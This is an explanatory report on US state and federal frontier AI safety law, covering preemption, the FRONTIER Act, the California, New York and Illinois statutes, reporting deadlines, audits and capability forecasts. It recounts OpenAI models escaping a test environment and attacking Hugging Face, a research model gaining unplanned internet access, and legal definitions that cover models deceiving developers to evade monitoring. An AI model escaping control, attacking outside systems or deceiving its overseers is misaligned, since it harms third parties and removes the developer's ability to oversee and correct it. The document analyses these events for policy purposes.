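# State and Federal Legislation on AI Safety in the United States, and the Difficulty of Passing It Within One Year

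## Who can set AI safety standards in the United States, and what does preemption mean?

In the United States, state legislatures and Congress can both pass laws that bind companies developing artificial intelligence (AI). When a state law conflicts with a valid federal law, the federal law prevails. This is called preemption, and much of the argument in Washington about AI safety since 2025 has been about it. Three states have written safety rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. Congress has not, and its members disagree about how much state law a federal law should preempt.

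### What counts as an AI safety standard

An AI safety standard is a legal duty on AI developers that aims to prevent severe harm. The duties under discussion are mostly procedural. A developer might have to publish a safety framework, which is its written plan for finding, measuring and reducing the gravest risks, report serious incidents to the government, or let an outside auditor check its work. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that publication and incident reports let officials and the public see how a company handles risk, and that audits keep compliance from becoming a formality.

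Most state AI laws deal with subjects other than AI safety standards. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a New York University count of 107 AI laws that forty-one states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states barred the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) treats children's online safety as a separate policy area. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) likewise separates bills on the most advanced models from bills on companion chatbots and automated decision-making.

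Safety standards differ from other AI laws in the kind of harm they address. They deal with rare events that could kill many people at once, and they bind the company that built the model. Laws on deepfakes or hiring deal with injuries to particular people and usually bind whoever used the AI. But a law that binds developers isn't necessarily a safety standard. Colorado's 2024 AI Act put substantial duties on developers, but its purpose was to prevent discrimination in housing, employment and similar decisions. Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a law that relies on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

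Legislators writing AI safety laws have mostly used computing power to single out the models that could do large-scale damage. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model.

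The bill's other central term is catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of three kinds: the model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could already find in public. State definitions are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, puts their thresholds at 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

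### Where the power comes from

States need no special permission to pass AI safety laws because they hold the police power, a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, notes that the federal government has no equivalent power.

Congress must rely on a power that the Constitution lists, and for AI the natural choice is the power to regulate commerce among the states. A company that sells the same model to customers across the country is engaged in interstate commerce. The FRONTIER Act accordingly defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce".

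The Commerce Clause also restrains the states, even where Congress has passed nothing. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it far more than their local benefits justify. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, discusses how the doctrine might apply to state AI laws. The doctrine looks like a weak constraint. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California animal-welfare law merely because it had large effects on a national market. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that existing state AI laws generally treat firms alike regardless of where they are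 based, and that AI companies already adapt their products to different jurisdictions. A challenger would need evidence that a specific law imposes an excessive burden, and could not rely only on the possibility that each state might write a different law.

The president and federal agencies have no general power to cancel state laws. They enforce what Congress has enacted, and an agency's regulation can override state law only if a statute gives the agency that authority. The federal office most directly involved in AI safety standards, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does not write binding rules for developers. CAISI, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that withdrew from its agreement would not break any safety law.

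When Congress acts within its powers, the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", which judges in every state must follow. The National Constitution Center notes that a valid federal statute overrides even a conflicting state constitution, and that Congress has at least some authority to bar states from regulating whole topics.

Congress's power to preempt state law has a limit. As Fu and Phillips-Robins explain, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not simply order states to stop legislating in a field. It must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved. That scheme can apparently be light. In 1978 Congress reduced federal regulation of airlines and, in the same law, barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services. But a law that only forbade state AI rules would be constitutionally doubtful.

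### Express, conflict and field preemption

In every preemption case, courts ask what Congress intended. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, bars states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California imposed additional rules, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held them preempted. Slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules, but the statute prohibited California from adding to the federal requirements.

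If a federal statute does not say whether it displaces state law, a court may still find that it does so by implication. Conflict preemption applies when it is impossible to obey both laws. The Supreme Court has given the example of a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law against selling avocados with less than 8%. Conflict preemption also applies when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules had deliberately left carmakers a choice among several kinds of passive restraint. The Court held that an injured driver could not sue under state law over the lack of a driver's airbag, because such suits would in effect have removed that choice.

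Field preemption, the broadest kind, bars states from regulating a subject even with rules that agree with the federal ones. It applies when Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that states have no room left to act. Nuclear safety is such a field, but it does not cover every state law about nuclear plants. California conditioned new plants on a finding that the country had a place to put spent fuel, and the Supreme Court upheld the law because the state's concern was economic rather than radiation safety.

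### Floors, ceilings and the clauses around them

Congress can avoid much of this guesswork by stating how far a federal rule should reach. A federal floor sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. For example, the federal statute on electronic fund transfers displaces inconsistent state laws, but a state law that gives consumers more protection does not count as inconsistent. A federal ceiling, such as the one in the meat inspection law, sets a limit that states may not exceed.

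A federal ceiling can still leave states a role. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that when Congress took over the regulation of nutrition labels, it let states enforce the federal rules but not change them. Congress can also treat states differently from one another. In 1967 it overrode state rules on car emissions and allowed only California to seek a waiver, which left carmakers with two standards to meet.

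A moratorium is a ban on state laws for a fixed period, with or without federal rules to replace them. The best-known AI example was a provision in the 2025 budget bill. According to R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The provision included no federal standard, and the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

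Most preemption provisions come with a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that survive. The FRONTIER Act's clause spares, among other things, state laws protecting minors and generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. According to Duke University (2022), the effect of such a clause depends heavily on its exact wording. Even a clause that covers a claim may not protect it. In the airbag case, the federal car-safety statute had a savings clause for common-law liability. The Court agreed that the clause kept the injured driver's claim outside the statute's express ban, but still held that the claim was preempted by implication.

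A sunset is a date on which a law, or one clause of it, expires unless Congress renews it. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. If only the preemption clause expires, the states get their power back and the federal duties stay, so the federal standard changes from a ceiling to something close to a floor. If the whole statute expires, the federal duties end as well.

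### A worked example: 72 hours or 15 days

Suppose a state law requires frontier developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, as New York's does, and a federal law allows 15 days. The 15-day rule is hypothetical; the FRONTIER Act's deadline is also 72 hours. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer discovers that an intruder has copied its newest model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model works. The developer must report the incident by Thursday, March 4, under the state law and by Tuesday, March 16, under the federal one.

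If the federal law is a floor, the state's deadline survives because it is stricter. The developer must report to the state by March 4 and to the federal government by March 16, though in practice it would probably send both the same report. If a state allowed 30 days, the federal 15-day deadline would override it. It can be hard to decide which law is more protective. A company could argue, for example, that a shorter deadline is not more protective because a hurried report misleads the officials who receive it. Congress can choose in advance who will decide. The federal law on real-estate settlements has the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decide whether a state law is inconsistent with it, and forbids the Bureau to find inconsistency where the state law protects consumers better.

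If the federal law is a ceiling, the state's 72-hour rule is preempted and the developer has until March 16 to file. The state could argue that the developer could easily have met both deadlines by filing early, but that argument would fail, as it did for California's slaughterhouse rules. The state might keep a small role, because the Supreme Court has read two federal statutes with the "in addition to, or different than" wording as allowing state requirements that match the federal ones. Under a similar clause, a state could probably enact its own 15-day deadline.

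If the federal law says nothing about preemption, a court would have to consider the implied kinds. A developer could comply with both laws by reporting on March 4, so the dispute would center on why Congress chose 15 days. If Congress wanted to give developers time to investigate before they reported, the state's deadline would defeat that purpose, and the case would resemble the one about airbags. If 15 days was only an outer limit, the closer precedent would be *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). In that case, federal rules let carmakers choose between two types of seatbelt, but the Court allowed a state-law claim to proceed because giving them that choice was not a significant goal of the regulation.

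The developer might also argue that frontier AI has become a federal field, perhaps on national security grounds. The Court has said that a detailed federal scheme does not by itself prove this. It has also sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, though Adkins and colleagues show that it applies this presumption inconsistently. The state's 72-hour rule would more likely than not survive, but nobody could be sure until a court ruled, so a cautious developer would still file by Thursday.

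### The position in December 2026

Three states have enacted frontier safety laws: California with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, New York with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in 2026. No federal statute sets comparable duties, and none preempts, or overrides, the three laws. The Congress that opens in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump, whose administration has pressed for preemption, will still be able to veto bills. The FRONTIER Act, as it stood in July 2026, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative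 Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute that provision is aimed at. Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is now reworking it so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one.

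## Why does it matter whether a law takes one year or several?

The case for passing a law quickly depends on how fast AI models are improving. If they changed slowly, a bill that took three years instead of one would delay protection by two years and do little other harm. But if they change quickly, the legislature may finish a bill written for models that companies have already replaced, or finish it after the harm it was meant to prevent has occurred. Researchers can now measure the rate of improvement, though they disagree about how to interpret the measurements.

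### How much changes in a year

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff estimate how long a human expert would need for each of many tasks, then fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to the task's length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

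If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach about 270 hours after one year, or nearly seven working weeks, and 2,700 hours after two, which is more than a year of full-time work.

These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. In a January update to the measure, METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months in its original data. At that rate, the horizon grows a little over threefold in one year and about elevenfold in two. A legislature now faces roughly as much change during one year of work on a bill as it would have faced in two years under the older trend.

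Even in the test, a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, so the figure does not mean that it can do any job of that length. Measurements of long horizons are also uncertain. In the January update, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the error range was 2.3 times the central estimate.

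A larger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check, unlike much real work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the results useful, but they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

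Data from inside the companies point to shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. The first claim is hard to dispute, since 46% on tasks of two to four hours is far short of 50% on tasks of 27 hours. But OpenAI's estimates for March were only 23% and 13%. With success rates at least doubling in seven months, the technology will still change substantially between a legislature's hearings on a bill and its vote.

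### Fast and slow forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the most important changes very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the group member with the shortest forecast gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

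The biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's forecast was a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". The forecast deserves attention because METR's staff saw the data, but it is fragile because almost nobody else can check that data.

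*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making AI research more efficient without much more computing power or data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this feedback loop is too weak to give it high odds. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the arguments of other sceptics, who say that each further gain in AI research is harder to achieve than the last.

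The difference between one year and three matters most if the decisive change in AI comes in 2028 or 2029. If Congress takes up a bill in January 2027, it would have a law in January 2028 if the process takes one year, and in January 2030 if it takes three. If the AI Futures Project is right, even the one-year law would probably come too late for the first superhuman AI researchers, and the rules that mattered would be those already in force in 2027. If full automation instead arrives around 2040, either law would be about a decade early, and two more years of drafting might be worthwhile.

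Nobody knows which case applies, so lawmakers have to weigh them by probability. Even Erdil's forecast, which is slower than Kokotajlo's, gives a 20% chance of such a large change within about two years. That chance would justify having basic rules early, even for someone who thinks the change will probably not happen. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

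### The events of 2026

Most lawmakers who want to move quickly argue from events that have already happened, above all an incident in July 2026, rather than from forecasts of superintelligence. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited and that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) adds that the activity went unnoticed for days and that OpenAI had chosen not to enable some safeguards during the test. Branch concludes that Congress should replace voluntary safety practices with enforceable standards.

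Members of Congress responded within days. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped control. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Senator Mark Warner cited the incident as a reason for government agencies to take part in testing. Warner had already proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before their public release. In September, senators of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

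The FRONTIER Act also appeared in July. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told the Los Angeles Times that the bill had been "a long time in the making" and might become law by the end of the year (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*). By early December it had not passed.

The July incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of a model and that the victim may not know whose model it is. It is weaker evidence for any particular bill. The models that escaped, which included an internal prototype, did so during a test. A rule that only required government testing before public release would not have stopped OpenAI from running its own tests first. A shutdown order helps only after somebody notices the problem, which took days in this case. A legislature that reacts to an incident within a week can easily write a rule that would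 not have prevented it.

On September 3, five state legislators who led the passage of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development, one that third parties could verify (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They said this should not replace action by governments, but that AI's pace would probably exceed "the current speed of government action". Their view supports urgency, but they also concede that even a quick legislature may be too slow on its own.

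Less than three weeks later, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the episode in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. An opponent of legislation could fairly say that OpenAI acted faster than any legislature could have. But OpenAI also decided by itself when to resume, and its pause bound no other developer. The episode shows that a company can halt frontier work at short notice, but not that another company would do so when a competitor was ahead.

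Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, gives another argument for acting early that does not depend on superintelligence. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone*, he compared AI with social media, which lawmakers are trying to regulate 10 to 20 years late. He warned that industry practices become harder to change once they are ingrained, although the same can be true of a law passed in haste.

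### The case against haste

Legislators may fix definitions before anyone knows what they should say. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a December panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. If a statute requires audits before such standards exist, auditors and the companies that pay them will have to invent the test. Companies then build their compliance systems around that test, and changing it becomes expensive. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after two years, which shows that early laws sometimes need rewriting. The objection is weaker for simpler duties, such as reporting the theft of a model, which don't depend on a mature science of auditing.

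Compute thresholds, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 operations, can go out of date even faster than definitions. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, so an equally capable model would fall outside the law. METR's work at Anthropic makes this a practical concern. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR says confidently that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found. The largest developers will probably stay above the threshold anyway because they keep training bigger models. An outdated threshold would first miss smaller companies that reach the same abilities with less computing.

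A weak law may also block a better one, mostly through federal preemption. A state can amend its own weak law, and the other 49 remain free to do more, but a weak federal ceiling stops all 50 from going further. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected at the December panel to a proposed three-year preemption provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI". At METR's current rate, the time horizon would double ten times in three years, a thousandfold increase. That extrapolates much too far to be a forecast, but even the older seven-month doubling rate gives a factor of about 35. The longer a federal ceiling lasts, the more Congress needs to get right when it writes the law.

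Legislators also have little evidence about which safety rules work. The state laws are new, and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to count how many a law has prevented. This is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements for now, but not to delay requiring disclosure, because the companies hold much of the missing evidence. As Mother Jones notes, outside evaluators get only the access that company policy allows. OpenAI itself says that the law should require laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. An early reporting law would give later legislators more evidence about which rules work.

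### Can legislators correct a fast law?

Supporters of speed reply that a law need not be right the first time. A sunset clause can force legislators to revisit it, and delegated rulemaking, in which a statute sets the goal and an agency fills in the details, lets the agency change those details without a new statute.

The reply is most convincing for state laws. Bores told Tech Brew that New York passed 774 laws in 2023 while Congress passed 27, and that the state regularly lets laws expire, renews them and changes them. He would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. These counts exaggerate the difference, since many state laws are minor, but a state legislature that meets every year can realistically return to a subject.

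Congress is less likely to renew an expired provision, because renewal requires new votes in both houses and a president willing to sign. If Congress deadlocks, the provision ends. Supporters of state regulation therefore have a reason to want the sunset on preemption, and developers have a reason to want it on their own duties.

Delegating to an agency avoids the need for new votes, but it is also slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them before the rule binds anyone. If that takes 18 months, METR's measure doubles five times, a 32-fold increase. The agency also needs people who understand the models, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned at the December panel whether existing agencies have enough of them. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous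 statute, so Congress would have to say clearly that the agency may change a compute threshold or a definition. A bill drafted in a hurry may leave that out.

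## What do the state AI safety laws require?

The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came into force first, on January 1, 2026. New York's legislature passed a different RAISE Act in 2025, but an amendment replaced it with text close to California's. Governor Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* began as SB 315.

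All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the worst incidents to the state. The laws differ most on outside audits, which only Illinois requires, and on how quickly developers must report incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
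| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish it, follow it and review it every year | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
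| Incidents that pose an imminent risk to life | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, and employees can sue | None in the act | Yes |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
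| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office handles registration | Attorney general; the agency handles registration |

### Which companies the laws cover

Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue rose from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties until January 2028, however capable its models were.

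Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each statute applies only to large developers, so an attorney general could not use it to fine a smaller frontier developer for hiding an incident.

Few models seem to have passed the threshold by mid-2026. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above 10^26 operations in May (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. The strictest tier of the European Union's AI Act starts at 10^25, so it would cover all of them, and regulators can add smaller models that they consider a systemic risk. The estimates probably miss some models, since none of the three state laws requires companies to publish how much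 computing they used.

The California Legislature expected its definitions to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, considering whether outsiders can verify which companies the definitions cover. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so a new threshold would require a new statute.

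### What the companies must write and publish

A safety framework must address ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The laws let each developer choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards, then require it to follow the framework it wrote.

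The duty to follow a published framework is the main thing the framework rules add. The leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily, as SB 53's findings acknowledge, but a company that broke a voluntary promise risked mainly its reputation. A large developer that breaks its framework in California now also risks a penalty of up to $1 million. CSIS observes that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice, while the heaviest ones failed.

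The duty has two weaknesses. First, a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later, although the report it must publish with the model might reveal the change sooner. Second, companies have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a framework that commits them to very little is hard to violate. New York's law is meant to limit this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's and Illinois's laws require them only to describe how they approach it. Nobody yet knows how much detail a court would demand.

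A developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must report basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Illinois also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

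The laws also cover models that the public cannot use, like the internal prototype that escaped OpenAI's test in July 2026. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York the office must agree to the change.

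### What counts as an incident

All three laws define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words, and the definition is narrow. It covers four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
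- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with a federal draft that did not require it. OpenAI's July incident caused no deaths or injuries, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had merely got past its safeguards.

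California's governor has asked for a wider definition of the incidents companies must report. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom told state agencies in September to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the attack on Hugging Face as an example of what the new definition should include.

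New York may be able to require more reporting without a new statute, because its law lets the office adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably ask for reports of serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, though a developer might challenge a regulation that went well beyond the statute's definition.

### A worked example: stolen weights

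If a large frontier developer discovers that an intruder has copied a model's weights, it does not have to file an incident report in California, New York or Illinois as long as the theft has led to no death or injury. The three states' laws require incident reports only for critical safety incidents, and such a theft does not count as one. The 24-hour rule has the same limit.

The company still has some obligations. In California and New York, it must follow its own framework, which has to describe how it responds to incidents. If the company promised in its framework to alert the government to a theft, failing to do so would be a violation. Illinois's framework requirement begins in 2028. In all three states, the company may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it falsely announced that its weights were secure, each state's attorney general could seek up to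 $1 million for a first violation.

Now suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 8, the company learns that the thief has used the model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient has died as a result. The theft has now resulted in a death, and the company must file three sets of reports:

- **New York:** the office in the Department of Financial Services, by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 11.
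- **Illinois:** the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and separately the attorney general, also by 9 a.m. on March 11.
- **California:** the Office of Emergency Services, by Tuesday, March 23.

If the attack is still going on and more patients are in imminent danger, the company must also tell a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 9. One call to the FBI would probably satisfy all three laws.

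The reports are short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a brief plain statement of what happened. The other two states' reporting forms must include the same items. The company can amend a report later, so it could send nearly the same document to every office on March 11.

It is harder to say when the clock starts. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, it starts when the company discovers the incident. The California statute doesn't define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises corporate lawyers to settle on a meaning. A company that strongly suspected its stolen model was behind the hospital attack, but had not confirmed it, might already have to report in New York but still be able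 to argue that it had not discovered an incident under California's law.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice would cover the theft itself. According to CSIS, it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory would probably have to report the stolen weights by March 6, two days before the attack on the hospital became known.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

Companies may be unwilling to file reports, so California and Illinois also protect employees who speak up. California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against them if they do. Large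 developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

A covered employee in California can sue over retaliation for a disclosure. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that SB 53 otherwise allows no private lawsuits over noncompliance.

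Illinois copied most of California's employee protections, but not its burden of proof. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act, which covers more than safety staff, to protect good-faith reports of violations. New York's final law has no whistleblower section. CSIS says an early version had one and calls its removal a missed opportunity.

Audit requirements had a similar history. New York's original bill required outside evaluation, and California's added such a requirement in July 2025, but both legislatures dropped it before the laws were final. CSIS attributes this to industry opposition. Illinois kept the requirement, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws.

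Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may insist on precautions such as having the auditor review them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

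The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules and whether its internal controls work, but not whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A developer could therefore follow a lax framework faithfully and receive a clean report. Even so, an auditor with access to unredacted records could catch a company that falsely claimed to have run tests, which readers of its website could not do.

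California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must publish the criteria by May 1, 2027. Developers still have some reason to use IVOs, because an audit under SB 813 counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm that a model caused.

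Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks mandatory audits could return under California's next governor.

### When a federal rule can take the place of a state one

Each of the three laws lets a developer meet state requirements by complying with a federal rule. This differs from preemption because the state chooses which federal rules qualify and can withdraw its approval.

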